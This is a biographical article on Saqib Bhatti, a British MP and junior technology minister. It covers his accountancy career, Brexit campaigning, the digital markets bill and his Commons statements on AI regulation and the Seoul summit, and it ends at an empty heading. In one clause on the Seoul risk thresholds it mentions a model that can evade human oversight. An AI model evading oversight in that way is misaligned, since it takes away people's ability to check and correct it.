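# Saqib Bhatti: from accountancy to Conservative MP and UK technology minister

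## Accountant, business leader and MP, 2007 to 2023

Saqib Bhatti (born 1985) is a British Conservative politician and chartered accountant. He has been an MP since December 2019, first for Meriden, a seat between Birmingham and Coventry, and since 2024 for its successor, Meriden and Solihull East. From November 2023 to July 2024 he was the junior minister for tech and the digital economy at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which was then responsible for UK policy on artificial intelligence.

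He has held posts at several ranks of British politics. A member of Parliament (MP) represents one constituency in the Commons, votes on new laws and questions the government. For many MPs in the governing party, the first extra job is parliamentary private secretary (PPS), an unpaid aide who sits behind a minister in debates and keeps the minister in touch with other MPs. A PPS is not a minister, but belongs to what journalists call the payroll vote. The Independent's *Full list of government departures over Boris Johnson's leadership* defines this as the MPs who would have to resign their positions to oppose the government.

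Departmental ministers hold one of three ranks. A secretary of state runs a department and normally sits in the Cabinet, a minister of state comes next, and a parliamentary under-secretary of state, the rank Bhatti held at DSIT, is the most junior. The main opposition party appoints shadow ministers, who speak for it on a department's work and question that department's ministers but do not run a department.

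### Accountancy

Bhatti grew up in Walsall, near Birmingham, and studied law at the London School of Economics. According to his website, the main source for his early career, he joined the accountancy firm Deloitte in 2007 and trained there as a chartered accountant and auditor. He specialised in auditing financial companies and in financial instruments.

An auditor examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they present a true and fair picture to people outside it, such as shareholders. Junior auditors do a lot of the checking, tracing samples of transactions back to contracts and bank statements. Financial instruments are contracts, such as loans, bonds and derivatives, that create an asset for one party and a liability or equity for the other. Some have no market price, so the company has to value them with a model, and the auditor has to decide whether the model's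 assumptions are reasonable.

In 2010 he moved to Younis Bhatti & Co, his father's accountancy firm on Broad Street in Birmingham, which serves small and medium-sized businesses. He became a director in 2012. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales recognised him as a "Rising Star" in 2016.

Bhatti earned his living from the firm until he entered Parliament. In his *Declaration of interests* to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a body of MPs from across the continent, he reported director's pay of £33,206 for the 2018/19 tax year and £28,458 for 2019/20. He stayed on the board after his election. *Changes to the Register of Members' Interests*, TheyWorkForYou's record of MPs' financial disclosures, lists him as a director paid only for work he performed until an update in December 2021, and then as an unpaid director until 13 November 2023, the day he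 became a minister.

Bhatti kept his shares in Younis Bhatti & Co. UK Parliament (2023) lists a holding of more than 15%, with no end date, and the transparency site OpenRealm's *Saqib Bhatti* still showed it on the register on 22 October 2026. Its exact size is not public because MPs need only declare that a holding is above the threshold. A stake in a local accountancy practice has no obvious bearing on AI policy, but when Bhatti speaks about small firms, he has a personal interest in the trade that serves them.

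### Business organisations

While working at the firm, Bhatti also held posts in Birmingham's business organisations, which gave him a public role some years before he stood for Parliament. He joined the board of what is now the Asian Business Chamber of Commerce in 2013, was its president from 2014 to 2018, and was then its honorary chairman until 2020.

He was also a director of the Greater Birmingham and Solihull Local Enterprise Partnership, responsible for business support. Local enterprise partnerships brought together council leaders and business people to set local economic priorities and steer public money towards them. In October 2015 Bhatti launched the partnership's Growth Hub, a single point of contact for firms looking for advice or support. According to Bhatti's website, the area has had more start-ups than anywhere outside London since 2014, but that lead would predate the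 hub, so the hub can hardly have caused it.

The most prominent of these jobs was the presidency of the Greater Birmingham Chambers of Commerce, which had about 3,000 members, lobbied for local firms and sold them services. He became president in 2018 and was, by his own account, the youngest since the organisation was founded in 1813. As president, he argued that business was a "force for good" and spoke about what firms could do on climate change, knife crime and social integration, a wider range of subjects than chambers' usual concerns, such as business rates and roads.

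In his PACE declaration, he reported no income from the chamber, the enterprise partnership or a Broad Street improvement company. He left the enterprise partnership on 10 November 2019, five days after winning the Conservative nomination in Meriden, and the chamber on 16 December, four days after the election. At New Year 2020 he received an MBE, a national honour, for his work on diversity and inclusion in business.

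### The Leave campaign

Bhatti's first national political role was in the June 2016 referendum on European Union (EU) membership. He sat on the national board of Vote Leave, the official Leave campaign, and launched Muslims for Britain, which worked alongside it. ConservativeHome's *Bhatti selected in Meriden. Lumsden selected in Aberdeen South* (2019) gives his title in Muslims for Britain as co-secretary general.

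He appealed to British Asian voters partly on immigration, arguing that EU policy kept South Asian migrants out and that leaving would make it easier for them to come. At the time, citizens of other EU countries could move to Britain and work without a visa, whereas people from Pakistan or India needed one, whatever their skills or family ties. A government that wanted lower immigration overall could therefore tighten the rules only for people from outside the EU.

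The weak point in the argument is that Britain already set its own visa rules for Pakistanis and Indians. Leaving the EU removed the preference for Europeans, but it did not oblige any government to admit more people from elsewhere. Any gain for South Asian migrants would depend on what ministers did next, and many Leave voters wanted less immigration of every kind. Leaving did make equal treatment possible, and the points-based system that replaced free movement in January 2021 put most European and non-European applicants under the same rules.

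According to Bhatti's website, he "is credited with delivering the Leave vote in Birmingham", but the site does not name anyone who gives him the credit. The city voted Leave by 227,251 votes to 223,451, or 50.4% to 49.6%, and Remain would have won there if about 1,900 people had switched sides. A campaign aimed at Muslim voters could have tipped so close a result in a city with a large Muslim population, but so could almost any other part of the Leave effort. Bhatti offers no polling or ward figures that would separate his group's influence from the rest. Leave's share in Birmingham was also well below the roughly 59% it won across the West Midlands region. It would be fair to say that he helped to win the vote in Birmingham, but "delivered" goes further than the evidence.

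### Meriden

Dame Caroline Spelman, the Conservative MP for Meriden since 1997, announced in September 2019 that she would stand down, blaming the abuse that had come with Brexit. The party had won the seat by 19,198 votes in 2017, so its members were in effect choosing the next MP. Bhatti was on a shortlist of three with Charlotte Hodivala, a former mayor of Sutton Coldfield, and Nick Timothy, who had resigned as joint chief of staff to the prime minister, Theresa May, after the party lost its majority in 2017. Members chose Bhatti in a secret ballot on the evening of 5 November 2019, according to the BBC's *Ex Downing Street chief Nick Timothy rejected as Meriden candidate*.

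Bhatti, the local candidate, beat a much better-known rival, though *Meriden Tories reject former Downing Street chief Nick Timothy* (Carlon, 2019) describes the shortlist as influenced by the national party. He registered £16,000 in campaign support through the local party, of which £7,000 came from an individual, Timothy Watts, and the rest from two companies in Birmingham and Oldbury.

At the general election of 12 December 2019, Bhatti won 34,358 votes, 63.4% of the total, and a majority of 22,836. UK Parliament's *General election for the constituency of Meriden on 12 December 2019* shows that the majority grew mainly because Labour's share fell by 5.6 points from 2017, while the Conservative share rose by only 1.4. Bhatti held a safe seat in a good year for his party, and the figures show little sign of a personal vote for or against him.

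Bhatti made his maiden speech, his first as an MP, on 26 February 2020 in a debate on the Environment Bill. As is customary, he praised his predecessor and his constituency, and he joked about Lady Godiva's protest against taxes and his own liking for low ones. The more substantial part, in the text on his website, was about inequality. He said life expectancy in Knowle, in the south of the constituency, was ten years longer than in Chelmsley Wood, eight miles to the north. His remedy was "social progress through economic progress". He wanted government to support business and let entrepreneurs take risks, because he saw the jobs they create as the only way to close such gaps.

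He also promised to protect the green belt and local quality of life from the side effects of big infrastructure projects. This was a difficult promise in a seat about to get a high-speed rail station, and he admitted that it was a "tricky topic". After Brexit, he wanted Britain to build new relationships with other countries while keeping its old ones, and to speak up for people facing persecution abroad.

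He said little about technology beyond naming the software company Oracle among the firms on a local business park. Early in his time in the Commons, he asked the trade secretary what the government was doing to help tech start-ups export. This was closer to his later brief, but the question was about trade.

### Aide to two secretaries of state

His first post was at the Department for International Trade, as PPS to Liz Truss, then its secretary of state. His exact start date is unclear. Civil Service World's *Latest civil service & public affairs moves* reported in October 2020 that the department had swapped the roles of its two aides, assigning Bhatti to Truss and Suzanne Webb to the other ministers. This implies that he had previously been PPS to the other ministers, and the magazine warned that any of the changes it listed might have happened before they were announced. History of Parliament's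 *Saqib Bhatti* gives only the years, 2020 to 2021.

Truss moved to the Foreign Office in September 2021. On 22 September Bhatti's old chamber, the Greater Birmingham Chambers of Commerce, announced in *Ex-Chamber president to support Health Secretary* (2021) that he had a new job with Sajid Javid at the Department of Health and Social Care. A month later, in an exchange in Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions*, he playfully welcomed his successors as trade aides, "who I am sure will do as good a job as the previous ones", before asking about the trade deal with New Zealand. Anne-Marie Trevelyan, the new trade secretary, thanked him for his time sitting behind the previous team.

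Press reports date Bhatti's resignation as Javid's PPS at the health department to 5 July 2022. History of Parliament gives 5 June, but this is almost certainly a slip for July, because the UK Government's *Parliamentary Private Secretaries* (2022), a list from that June, still has him in the post.

That resignation was part of the collapse of Boris Johnson's government. Chris Pincher, the deputy chief whip (one of the MPs in charge of party discipline), had been suspended from the parliamentary party over allegations that he had groped two men at a London club. Downing Street first denied that Johnson had known of earlier allegations when he gave Pincher the job, then admitted that he had. Javid resigned shortly after 6 pm, and the chancellor, Rishi Sunak, followed within minutes. The Spectator timed Bhatti's departure at 7.51 pm, three minutes after the first PPS to go.

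Bhatti's resignation letter, which Westside BID's *Westside's Saqib Bhatti resigns from government over Boris Johnson controversy* (2022) quotes, was about standards in public life. He wrote that the events of "the past few months" had undermined public trust and that "my conscience will not allow me to continue to support this administration". That period began well before the Pincher affair, and he added that he had been grappling with the question for some time. As a PPS whose minister had just resigned, he arguably had little job left to lose, but he left while Johnson was insisting that he would stay, and before most of the others. The Independent eventually counted 59 departures, 22 of them PPSs. Johnson announced two days after Bhatti's resignation that he would step down.

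Bhatti backed Truss, his former boss, in the leadership contest that followed, saying she understood that business needs government to get out of the way. On 30 September 2022, when Truss was prime minister, he became the Conservative Party's vice-chairman for business, an unpaid, part-time job that he kept under Sunak until he became a minister. He also joined the Foreign Affairs Committee on 29 November 2022. This select committee, a permanent group of MPs from several parties, examines the work of the Foreign Office.

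### Two technology bills

A public bill committee examines a single bill clause by clause and votes on amendments, and the governing party normally has a majority on it. UK Parliament lists Bhatti as a member of five such committees between September 2021 and February 2023. Two dealt with technology and are his main recorded involvement with technology law before he joined DSIT.

The first was the committee on the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Bill, on which he sat from 2 to 22 March 2022. The bill had two largely separate halves, one of which set security requirements for internet-connected devices such as phones, televisions and speakers. Valerie Vaz's *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Bill, Report Stage and Third Reading*, a summary by a Labour MP, highlights its ban on default passwords. If every camera of one model ships with the same password,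 anyone who learns it can get into all those whose owners never changed it. The ban requires the manufacturer to fix the problem once, instead of leaving it to thousands of customers.

The other half changed the rules under which telecoms companies install equipment on other people's land. It allowed for a time limit on court disputes over renewing the agreements that permit this, and widened the temporary orders that the parties could seek during a renewal.

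Bhatti's own part looks small. Streetguide's *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Bill (First sitting)* (2022) marks members who attended with a dagger, and Bhatti has none for 15 March, when the committee was due to hear witnesses. He has one for 22 March in Parallel Parliament's *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Bill (Fifth sitting)* (2022). The dagger shows only that a member attended, not whether he spoke. Bhatti was also Javid's PPS at the time, so he could not have voted against the government and kept his post.

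The second committee considered the Online Safety Bill in December 2022. This much larger and more disputed measure placed duties on social media companies and search engines to deal with illegal content and protect children. An earlier committee had already examined the bill, but on 5 December the Commons unusually sent some clauses back to committee because the government wanted to change them. Bhatti was a member from 7 to 15 December, and Hansard, the official report of Parliament, lists him as present on the 13th in *Online Safety Bill (First sitting)* (2022).

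The main change was to drop proposed duties on the largest platforms to assess the risk from speech that is lawful but may harm adults, and to state how they would treat it. Critics, many of them Conservatives, had feared that these duties would lead companies to delete legal posts as a precaution. Platforms would instead have to apply their own published terms consistently and give adult users tools to filter what they saw. The protections for children became stronger.

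Global Partners Digital (2022), a group that works on human rights and internet policy, complained of the "breakneck speed" of the process and noted that the committee approved all the tabled amendments. Bhatti was on the government side of the committee, which passed the changes within about a week. By then he was a party vice-chairman, a post that The Independent had counted in the payroll vote that summer, so he was probably no freer to dissent than he had been in March.

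Bhatti's work on the two committees would have shown him two ways of regulating technology, but his membership is weaker evidence of what he thought. One bill set a fixed technical requirement for manufacturers, and the other gave companies a duty to manage risk. Paul Scully, the minister whose job at DSIT Bhatti took over in November 2023, set out the government's aims for the online safety changes in a written statement, which is summarised in the law firm Wiggin's *Public Bill Committee calls for evidence on recommittal of certain clauses*.

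## Minister for tech and the digital economy, November 2023 to July 2024

### The appointment

Scully lost his job in a reshuffle that Rishi Sunak, by then prime minister, began on 13 November 2023 by sacking the home secretary, Suella Braverman. Bhatti replaced Scully, and Michelle Donelan stayed on as secretary of state at DSIT, according to UKTN's *Reshuffle 2023* (2023), a guide to the changes for the tech industry. George Freeman, the science minister, resigned and Andrew Griffith succeeded him.

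Bhatti probably took over from Paul Scully on Tuesday 14 November 2023, though his official biography, *Saqib Bhatti MP*, gives 13 November as his first day. UKTN's *Minister for Tech and the Digital Economy Paul Scully sacked* (2023) quotes a Tuesday post in which Scully joked about hearing the news "this evening", and Bhatti later told MPs that he was appointed on the Tuesday.

It was his first ministerial post. In *Saqib becomes a Minister in the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology* (2023), a notice on his website, Bhatti said the country was "on the brink of huge innovation". According to the notice, he gave up his party and select committee posts, as well as a post as parliamentary private secretary at the Department for Culture, Media and Sport, which he had held since September 2022. Donelan ran that department, which was then still in charge of digital policy, until February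 2023. If the September 2022 date is right, Bhatti already knew some of his new brief, and his place on the committee that reconsidered the Online Safety Bill is easier to explain.

DSIT was nine months old when he arrived. Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed* describes the department's abolition in July 2026.

### The portfolio

The UK Government's *List of Ministerial Responsibilities* (April 2024) lists ten areas of work for Bhatti. Online safety policy covered the duties on internet companies he had already encountered in committee, and the National Security Online Information Team, officials who look for disinformation that threatens national security. Digital regulation mainly meant new competition rules for the largest technology companies.

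Digital skills policy is about training people to work with technology. One of its forums was the Digital Skills Council, where Bhatti took over from Scully as co-chair. Digital inclusion policy is about people who cannot get online because they lack a device, an affordable connection or the confidence to use one. Digital identity policy is about ways for people to prove their age or identity online without showing a passport or a gas bill.

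He was also responsible for relations with the technology industry and for international tech strategy, including Britain's position in the bodies that set technical standards for the internet. He covered economic security where it concerned technology, which included the semiconductor strategy. He supported the government's AI programme in the Commons and was DSIT's disability champion, a role each department gives to one of its ministers.

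The boundaries between his job and his colleagues' were not obvious. Bhatti covered computer chips and Griffith covered quantum technology. Julia Lopez, who split her time between DSIT and the culture department, covered broadband and data, and Viscount Camrose covered cyber security. Donelan had overall responsibility, and her entry included the "Online Safety Bill", which had become an act six months earlier. The list is therefore a better guide to who answered questions on a subject than to who made the decisions.

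### Answering for AI in the Commons

Camrose had been at DSIT since March 2023 and was the minister for AI and intellectual property. He sat in the House of Lords and could not speak in the Commons chamber, so Bhatti took on an AI role to answer MPs' questions. That role included speaking for the AI Safety Institute, which the government had launched in November 2023 to test advanced AI models.

Officially, the two men had much the same task. The official list describes each as "supporting the delivery of" the AI programme in his own House, and mentions the institute only under Bhatti. Both held the rank of parliamentary under-secretary, and Donelan oversaw the whole programme.

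In practice, Camrose was closer to the policy. On 28 November 2023, two weeks after Bhatti's appointment, the Lords Communications and Digital Select Committee questioned Camrose about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Two deputy directors from DSIT's AI teams sat with him. The transcript, *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), records him explaining the institute's purposes and budget and discussing whether Britain should build its own language model. He also defended the closure of the AI Council, an expert group that had advised ministers, and conceded that the tone of the government's March 2023 AI White Paper had stressed innovation "perhaps at the expense of safety".

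Bhatti's role was closer to a spokesman's. He could choose what to emphasise, but he was defending a policy others had written before he arrived, so his speeches on AI are better evidence of the government's position than of his own views.

### The digital markets bill

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill is the best-documented example of how the job worked. UK Parliament lists Kemi Badenoch's Department for Business and Trade as its sponsor, rather than Bhatti's department. Scully had spoken for the bill in committee. Bhatti now shared responsibility for it with Kevin Hollinrake, a junior business minister who handled consumer law, such as the rules on subscriptions, while Bhatti handled digital markets.

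One or two firms often come to dominate an online market. A service with many users attracts more of them and collects more data, so a newcomer with a better product may still fail to catch up. Ordinary competition law deals with abuses after they happen, often following years of investigation. The bill instead allowed the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), through its Digital Markets Unit, to set rules in advance for a handful of very large companies.

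After an investigation, the CMA could designate a company as having "strategic market status" if it was large enough and had both entrenched market power and a strategically significant position in a particular digital activity. The CMA could then impose conduct requirements, which are rules written for that company. One might, for example, stop it from making it hard for users to switch between operating systems. If these requirements were not enough, the CMA could order broader changes. Fines could reach 10% of worldwide turnover. As a last resort in disputes over payment, such as between a platform and a newspaper whose articles it used, the CMA could ask each side for a final offer and pick one.

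The bill had its report stage, at which the whole Commons can amend what a committee has approved, on 20 November 2023. Bhatti had been in the job for less than a week, and said colleagues had told him he had been "thrown in at the deep end" (Parallel Parliament, *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill*, 2023). The first group for debate contained more than 60 government amendments, which he can hardly have designed in that time.

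Many of the amendments were technical, and some helped smaller firms, which gained a clearer right to make joint submissions in payment disputes. Others tightened control of the regulator. The CMA would have to give its reasons for a conduct requirement, including the benefits it expected for consumers, and the secretary of state would have to approve its guidance. The arguments were mostly about three other changes:

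- **Proportionality.** The bill had let the CMA impose a conduct requirement if it thought this "appropriate". The new word was "proportionate".
- **Appeals against fines.** A company could now challenge a fine "on the merits", so that a tribunal could decide that the amount was wrong and set another. The CMA's other decisions stayed under judicial review, in which a tribunal asks whether the regulator acted lawfully, fairly and rationally, not whether it would have decided the same way.
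- **The benefits exemption.** The CMA could drop an investigation if a company showed that its conduct did users more good than harm. The conduct had previously had to be "indispensable" to those benefits, and the government removed that word.

Labour's Alex Davies-Jones thought the last change replaced a familiar legal test with an untested one. In the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill Debate* (Parallel Parliament, 2023), she warned that big companies could use it to escape the rules or to overwhelm the CMA with claims. She also feared that merits appeals would reduce fines and so weaken the incentive to comply. She said Scully had given assurances in committee that the government would not weaken the appeals process, and she called the change a U-turn. But she welcomed the decision to keep judicial review for everything except penalties.

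Conservative backbenchers disagreed about allowing merits appeals against CMA fines. Damian Collins, a former tech minister, asked whether anyone had really feared that the CMA would act disproportionately. John Penrose said that water and energy companies had to challenge their regulators' fines by judicial review, and asked why large tech platforms should get a "special deal". Sir Jacob Rees-Mogg welcomed merits appeals as a check on unelected regulators. Sir Robert Buckland wanted to extend them to the CMA's other decisions for the first three years.

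Bhatti denied any special deal. He pointed to the size of the fines and said the change matched existing law on mergers and market investigations, where companies could already appeal against penalties on the merits. This was a reasonable answer on consistency, but it did not explain why the water and energy regulators were different. On the exemption, he insisted that the threshold was just as high, because a company would still have to prove that there was no other reasonable, practical way to get the same benefits with less harm to competition.

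Bhatti was less sure on proportionality. When Sir Jeremy Wright, another Conservative, asked whether the new test applied only to the CMA's original decision and left the standard for appeals unchanged, Bhatti agreed that it did. He later told MPs that companies would have "greater scope to challenge" whether the CMA's interventions were proportionate. Both statements can be true, because a tribunal can apply the same judicial review standard and also examine whether the CMA breached its extra duty. But Bhatti did not explain this, and when Buckland pressed him he offered to write to the MPs concerned. He made the same offer to Collins, who worried that companies would use the new word to delay the CMA at the end of an already long process.

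MPs rejected Labour's amendment on the exemption by 275 votes to 196. Bhatti agreed to meet the National Union of Journalists, which wanted fair payment for news content.

The same arguments resumed in the spring, and other ministers answered them. Camrose opened the bill's report stage in the Lords on 11 March 2024, and peers voted to undo several of the November changes, as the News Media Association's *Peers Move To Strengthen New Regime For Digital Markets* (2024) reported with approval. The association represents news publishers, who stood to gain from a strong regulator. UK Parliament's *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill*, a record of the two Houses' disagreements, shows that peers wanted to restore the words "appropriate" and "indispensable".

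On 30 April Hollinrake asked MPs to overturn those votes. Collins, in Parallel Parliament's *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill Debate* (2024), complained that ministers kept claiming to have struck the right balance but "never really explain why". He gave the example of an app store that overcharges each customer slightly. Its owner could call a big intervention disproportionate, even if the charges helped it keep rivals out. Hollinrake replied that the CMA had to act proportionately anyway, partly because of property rights under the European Convention on Human Rights. If so, the amendment changed very little, and it is hard to see how it could have improved the balance. Bhatti had not resolved that difficulty in November, and Hollinrake did not either.

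The word "proportionate" stayed in the bill, which became law on 24 May 2024, two days after Sunak called a general election. In *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act becomes law*, Cran and Ross (2024) attribute its quick finish to the "wash-up", the few days before an election when the parties agree which unfinished bills to pass. Bhatti had defended the digital part of the bill at an important stage, but the policy predated his appointment, and Hollinrake largely handled the last Commons debates.

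### Chips, online safety and digital identity

Bhatti also inherited much of the rest of his portfolio. The government had published its semiconductor strategy in May 2023, with up to £1 billion over ten years for areas such as research, chip design and compound semiconductors, which are made from two or more elements and work better than silicon for some purposes, such as power electronics. Ministers had decided not to pay for a large silicon chip factory. Camrose told the Lords committee that one would cost "multiple tens of billions of pounds" and might well fail. Although semiconductors were in Bhatti's portfolio, Camrose answered the question because he handled all of DSIT's business in the Lords.

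In March 2024 Britain joined the Chips Joint Undertaking, a European research programme, and set aside £35 million to support British participants. This was in Bhatti's area, but it depended on Britain's agreement in September 2023 to return to Horizon Europe, the European Union's main research fund. Donelan and the science minister were responsible for Horizon.

The main online safety law, the Online Safety Act, had already passed in October 2023. It left the detailed codes of practice to Ofcom, the communications regulator, which began consulting on the first of them on 9 November, a few days before the reshuffle. The duties on illegal content took effect only in March 2025, eight months after Bhatti left office. He could explain the act and answer for its progress, but he had little say over what the codes would require.

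Some of this work was routine correspondence. *Letter from Saqib Bhatti MP* (Bhatti, 2024), which the Lords published on 19 March, contains DSIT's response to the work of a Lords committee on democracy and digital technologies. Officials usually draft such replies for the minister to sign.

The Data Protection and Digital Information Bill would have given a legal basis to the government's digital identity standards, which cover companies that check people's identities online. Unlike the digital markets bill, it did not get through the wash-up. Parliament later passed a version of these provisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, under Labour.

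## What he said about AI in office

### The policy he defended

Bhatti had been in office for less than three months when the government settled the AI policy he would defend in the Commons. On 6 February 2024 DSIT published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the government's response to the consultation on the March 2023 White Paper. The government confirmed that it would not pass a general AI law and would instead ask existing regulators to apply five principles in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to challenge decisions. For example, the Information Commissioner's Office would deal with AI that uses personal data, and the Financial Conduct Authority with AI in banks.

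The case for this regulator-led approach is that AI causes different harms in different sectors. Health and financial regulators, for example, already know what problems to look for in a chatbot that gives medical advice or a program that scores loan applications. The principles were non-statutory, as Mondaq's *UK government response to AI regulation consultation* notes, so regulators could enforce them only through powers they had under other laws.

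The approach works less well for the large general-purpose models that other companies build their products on. The developer of such a model may not sell anything in a regulated sector, and no regulator had the job of checking the model itself before release. The AI Safety Institute partly filled this gap by looking for dangerous capabilities and telling the developers what it found. But the developers gave access voluntarily, and the institute could not stop them from releasing a model.

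Computer Weekly's *UK government responds to AI whitepaper consultation* reported that the government would consider "targeted binding requirements" for companies developing highly capable systems. It also reported that the government was putting more than £100 million of new money into AI projects, including £10 million to help regulators build their expertise. Regulators had until the end of April to publish their plans for AI.

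### The February 2024 meeting

On 26 February Bhatti discussed the policy with the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI, an informal group of MPs and peers that also invites outside experts. He had volunteered to come. The published account, APPG AI's *Feedback on the Government Response to the White Paper Consultation* (2024), is good evidence of the positions he took, but not of his exact words. It is labelled a "creative transcript", leaves out parts of the discussion and contains slips. In it, Bhatti appears to call himself Secretary of State, and he refers to the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, correctly named on his website, as the "Reporting" Standard.

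Bhatti told the group that the government expected to need binding measures for the most capable systems eventually, but that voluntary cooperation was working for now. He contrasted this with the European Union, which he said had just legislated, although the European Parliament did not vote on the AI Act until March.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer and the group's co-chair, saw some progress in the White Paper response and agreed with Bhatti that standards were important. These are agreed methods for tasks such as testing a system, managing its risks and auditing it, and companies normally choose whether to adopt them. Clement-Jones asked how the government could get companies to use standards widely without making them mandatory. He could not see how anyone could rely on regulators who only set out their intentions and had no real authority to enforce them.

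Bhatti replied that the government's emphasis on regulators would make them deliver. He said he was not against legislating, but that binding measures at that point would risk derailing Britain's progress in innovation. He added that, to his astonishment, a member of the European Parliament who had helped to steer the AI Act had told him Britain had got it right, and that he had heard much the same from the AI company DeepMind and from Imperial College.

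Bhatti's answer was mostly about timing, but Clement-Jones had asked about enforcement. Publishing a plan commits a regulator to do certain work but puts no new duty on companies. Bhatti could have pointed out that the information and financial regulators already had the power to impose large fines, which would have met part of the objection, though not the part about developers outside any regulated sector. DeepMind's approval is weak evidence, because binding rules would have covered the company.

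Zoe Webster, AI director at the telecoms group BT, told the meeting that companies were keeping AI to internal uses because they could not be sure the underlying models were safe to use with customers. She said suppliers struggled to answer even basic questions about the systems they were selling. Her account gave a reason to doubt that binding rules would hold innovation back. She wanted the government to require companies to report incidents, and to make the commitments from the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park mandatory "sooner rather than later".

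Rules that cost a developer money may therefore save its customers money. BT is only one company, but its experience suggests that Bhatti's trade-off between regulation and innovation depended on whether he meant innovation by developers or by their customers. Bhatti told Webster that trust would grow as standards developed. Yatin Mahandru of the technology company Cognizant asked whether publicly funded regulators could keep up with companies that could outspend them. In his published reply, Bhatti did not say whether the £10 million he had already mentioned was enough.

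Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, asked what binding rules for frontier AI would contain. Bhatti referred him to the White Paper response and said he would not give a personal opinion with his officials present. He said that someone would have to make a critical judgement if a model failed its safety tests, and warned developers that the government would not stand by if they stopped taking part in voluntary testing.

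The warning was the toughest thing he said that day, but ministers had no specific power to make a developer hand over a model for testing. If persuasion failed, they would have needed a new law, and a company could release a model long before Parliament passed one.

### Misinformation, elections and bias

Bhatti said more about harms that people could already see. Dean Russell, a Conservative MP, asked who would be liable if somebody used a company's AI tool to commit fraud or influence an election. Bhatti talked about the Online Safety Act and the Defending Democracy Taskforce, a group of ministers and officials under the security minister, Tom Tugendhat, but did not say who would be liable. He said he believed misinformation and disinformation (false information spread deliberately) were a greater threat than the general challenges that more advanced language models might bring. He said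 he had seen some of the problem himself when, as a British Muslim MP, he received a lot of online abuse after a vote on a ceasefire in Gaza.

This ranking is a little surprising from the minister who answered for the institute that tested such models. But Bhatti was replying to a question about elections, with a general election due within a year, and he may have meant only that misinformation was more urgent. The two risks also overlap, since a better model can produce more convincing fakes at lower cost. One sentence in an edited transcript is weak evidence of his overall view.

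He took a similar line with social media companies and AI developers. He told the group's other co-chair, Stephen Metcalfe, that social media companies did not need to wait for legislation before acting, and that he was willing to keep calling them back until they met the necessary standards. One large difference was that Parliament had already passed the Online Safety Act, so these companies knew that enforcement was coming.

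Lord Taylor of Warwick, a Conservative peer, asked what Bhatti was doing about AI bias, which worried many people in minority groups. Bhatti said that he shared the concern, as a legislator and as a member of an ethnic minority, and that he made a point of asking what would happen to a community when the police used AI models. He said that statistics might not give a model a complete picture, and that its output could then influence police decisions in unintended ways.

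Arrest figures, for example, depend partly on where officers patrol, so a model that learns from them may rate a heavily policed area as more criminal than it is. If the police respond by sending more officers there, they will probably make more arrests, and the new figures will seem to confirm the model's rating.

Bhatti's remedies were rigorous testing and more contact with civil society groups, and he invited anyone with concerns to meet him. Earlier in the meeting, he had cited the Post Office scandal as a warning against blind faith in technology. Courts had convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters on evidence from the faulty Horizon accounting system. He offered as one way to build trust the transparency standard, which public bodies use to publish what their algorithmic tools do and why they have them. Publishing this information helps outsiders find a biased tool but does not correct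 the bias.

David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute complained that the debate about AI had narrowed to safety over the previous six months. He wanted the government to put strict transparency and accountability requirements on organisations first and leave technical work freer. Bhatti would not rank the principles and said the government had to make progress on all of them at once.

### The Seoul summit statement

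On 21 February, the Conservative MP Luke Evans asked in the Commons for an update on bringing more countries into the work on AI safety, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2024). Bhatti had more to report after the AI Seoul summit of 21 and 22 May, which Britain co-hosted with South Korea. Donelan had gone to Seoul, and Bhatti made the statement to MPs on 23 May, the day after Sunak called the general election. Streetguide's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the debate.

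He announced that 16 companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Zhipu AI from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates among the signatories. Each company that did not already have a safety framework agreed to publish one before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework would explain how the company measured its models' risks and the threshold at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable.

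Governments made a looser agreement to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, such as a model that helps somebody acquire a biological weapon or that can evade human oversight, but they had not yet agreed on any threshold. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* describes countries as having signed up to "developing proposals". Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed the ministerial statement, according to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

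Bhatti also reported a plan for a network of public AI safety institutes. He said that Britain had set up the first such institute and that the United States, Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the EU had since set up their own. Members would share what they learned about models' capabilities and limitations, and about safety incidents. Ten countries and the EU back the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024).

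He then summarised an interim scientific report on advanced AI by an international team under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. One of its findings was that all existing methods for assessing a model's risks had limitations. This was awkward for the rest of his statement, because a threshold is of little use if nobody can reliably tell whether a model has crossed it.

#### What the companies had promised

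Near the start of his account, Bhatti described the companies' pledge too narrowly. He said they would refrain from releasing new models if the risks were too high, but the commitment also covers development. He then accurately quoted their promise that, in extreme cases, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations could not keep the risks below the thresholds. That passage follows a UK government press release almost word for word.

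Later, speaking without a script, he made the pledge sound stronger. When Mark Logan, a Conservative MP, asked about keeping China involved, Bhatti said the companies had agreed in writing not to develop or deploy models "that test the thresholds". But under the pledge, a company could still release a dangerous model if it believed its safeguards reduced the risk enough.

Each company would set its own thresholds and publish the details before the French summit, though Bhatti also gave the impression that the summit would settle them. *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, says that the thresholds mark the risks "deemed by it to be 'intolerable'", where "it" is the company. Companies would take advice from their home governments "as appropriate", but those governments would not have a veto.

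#### Chris Bryant's questions

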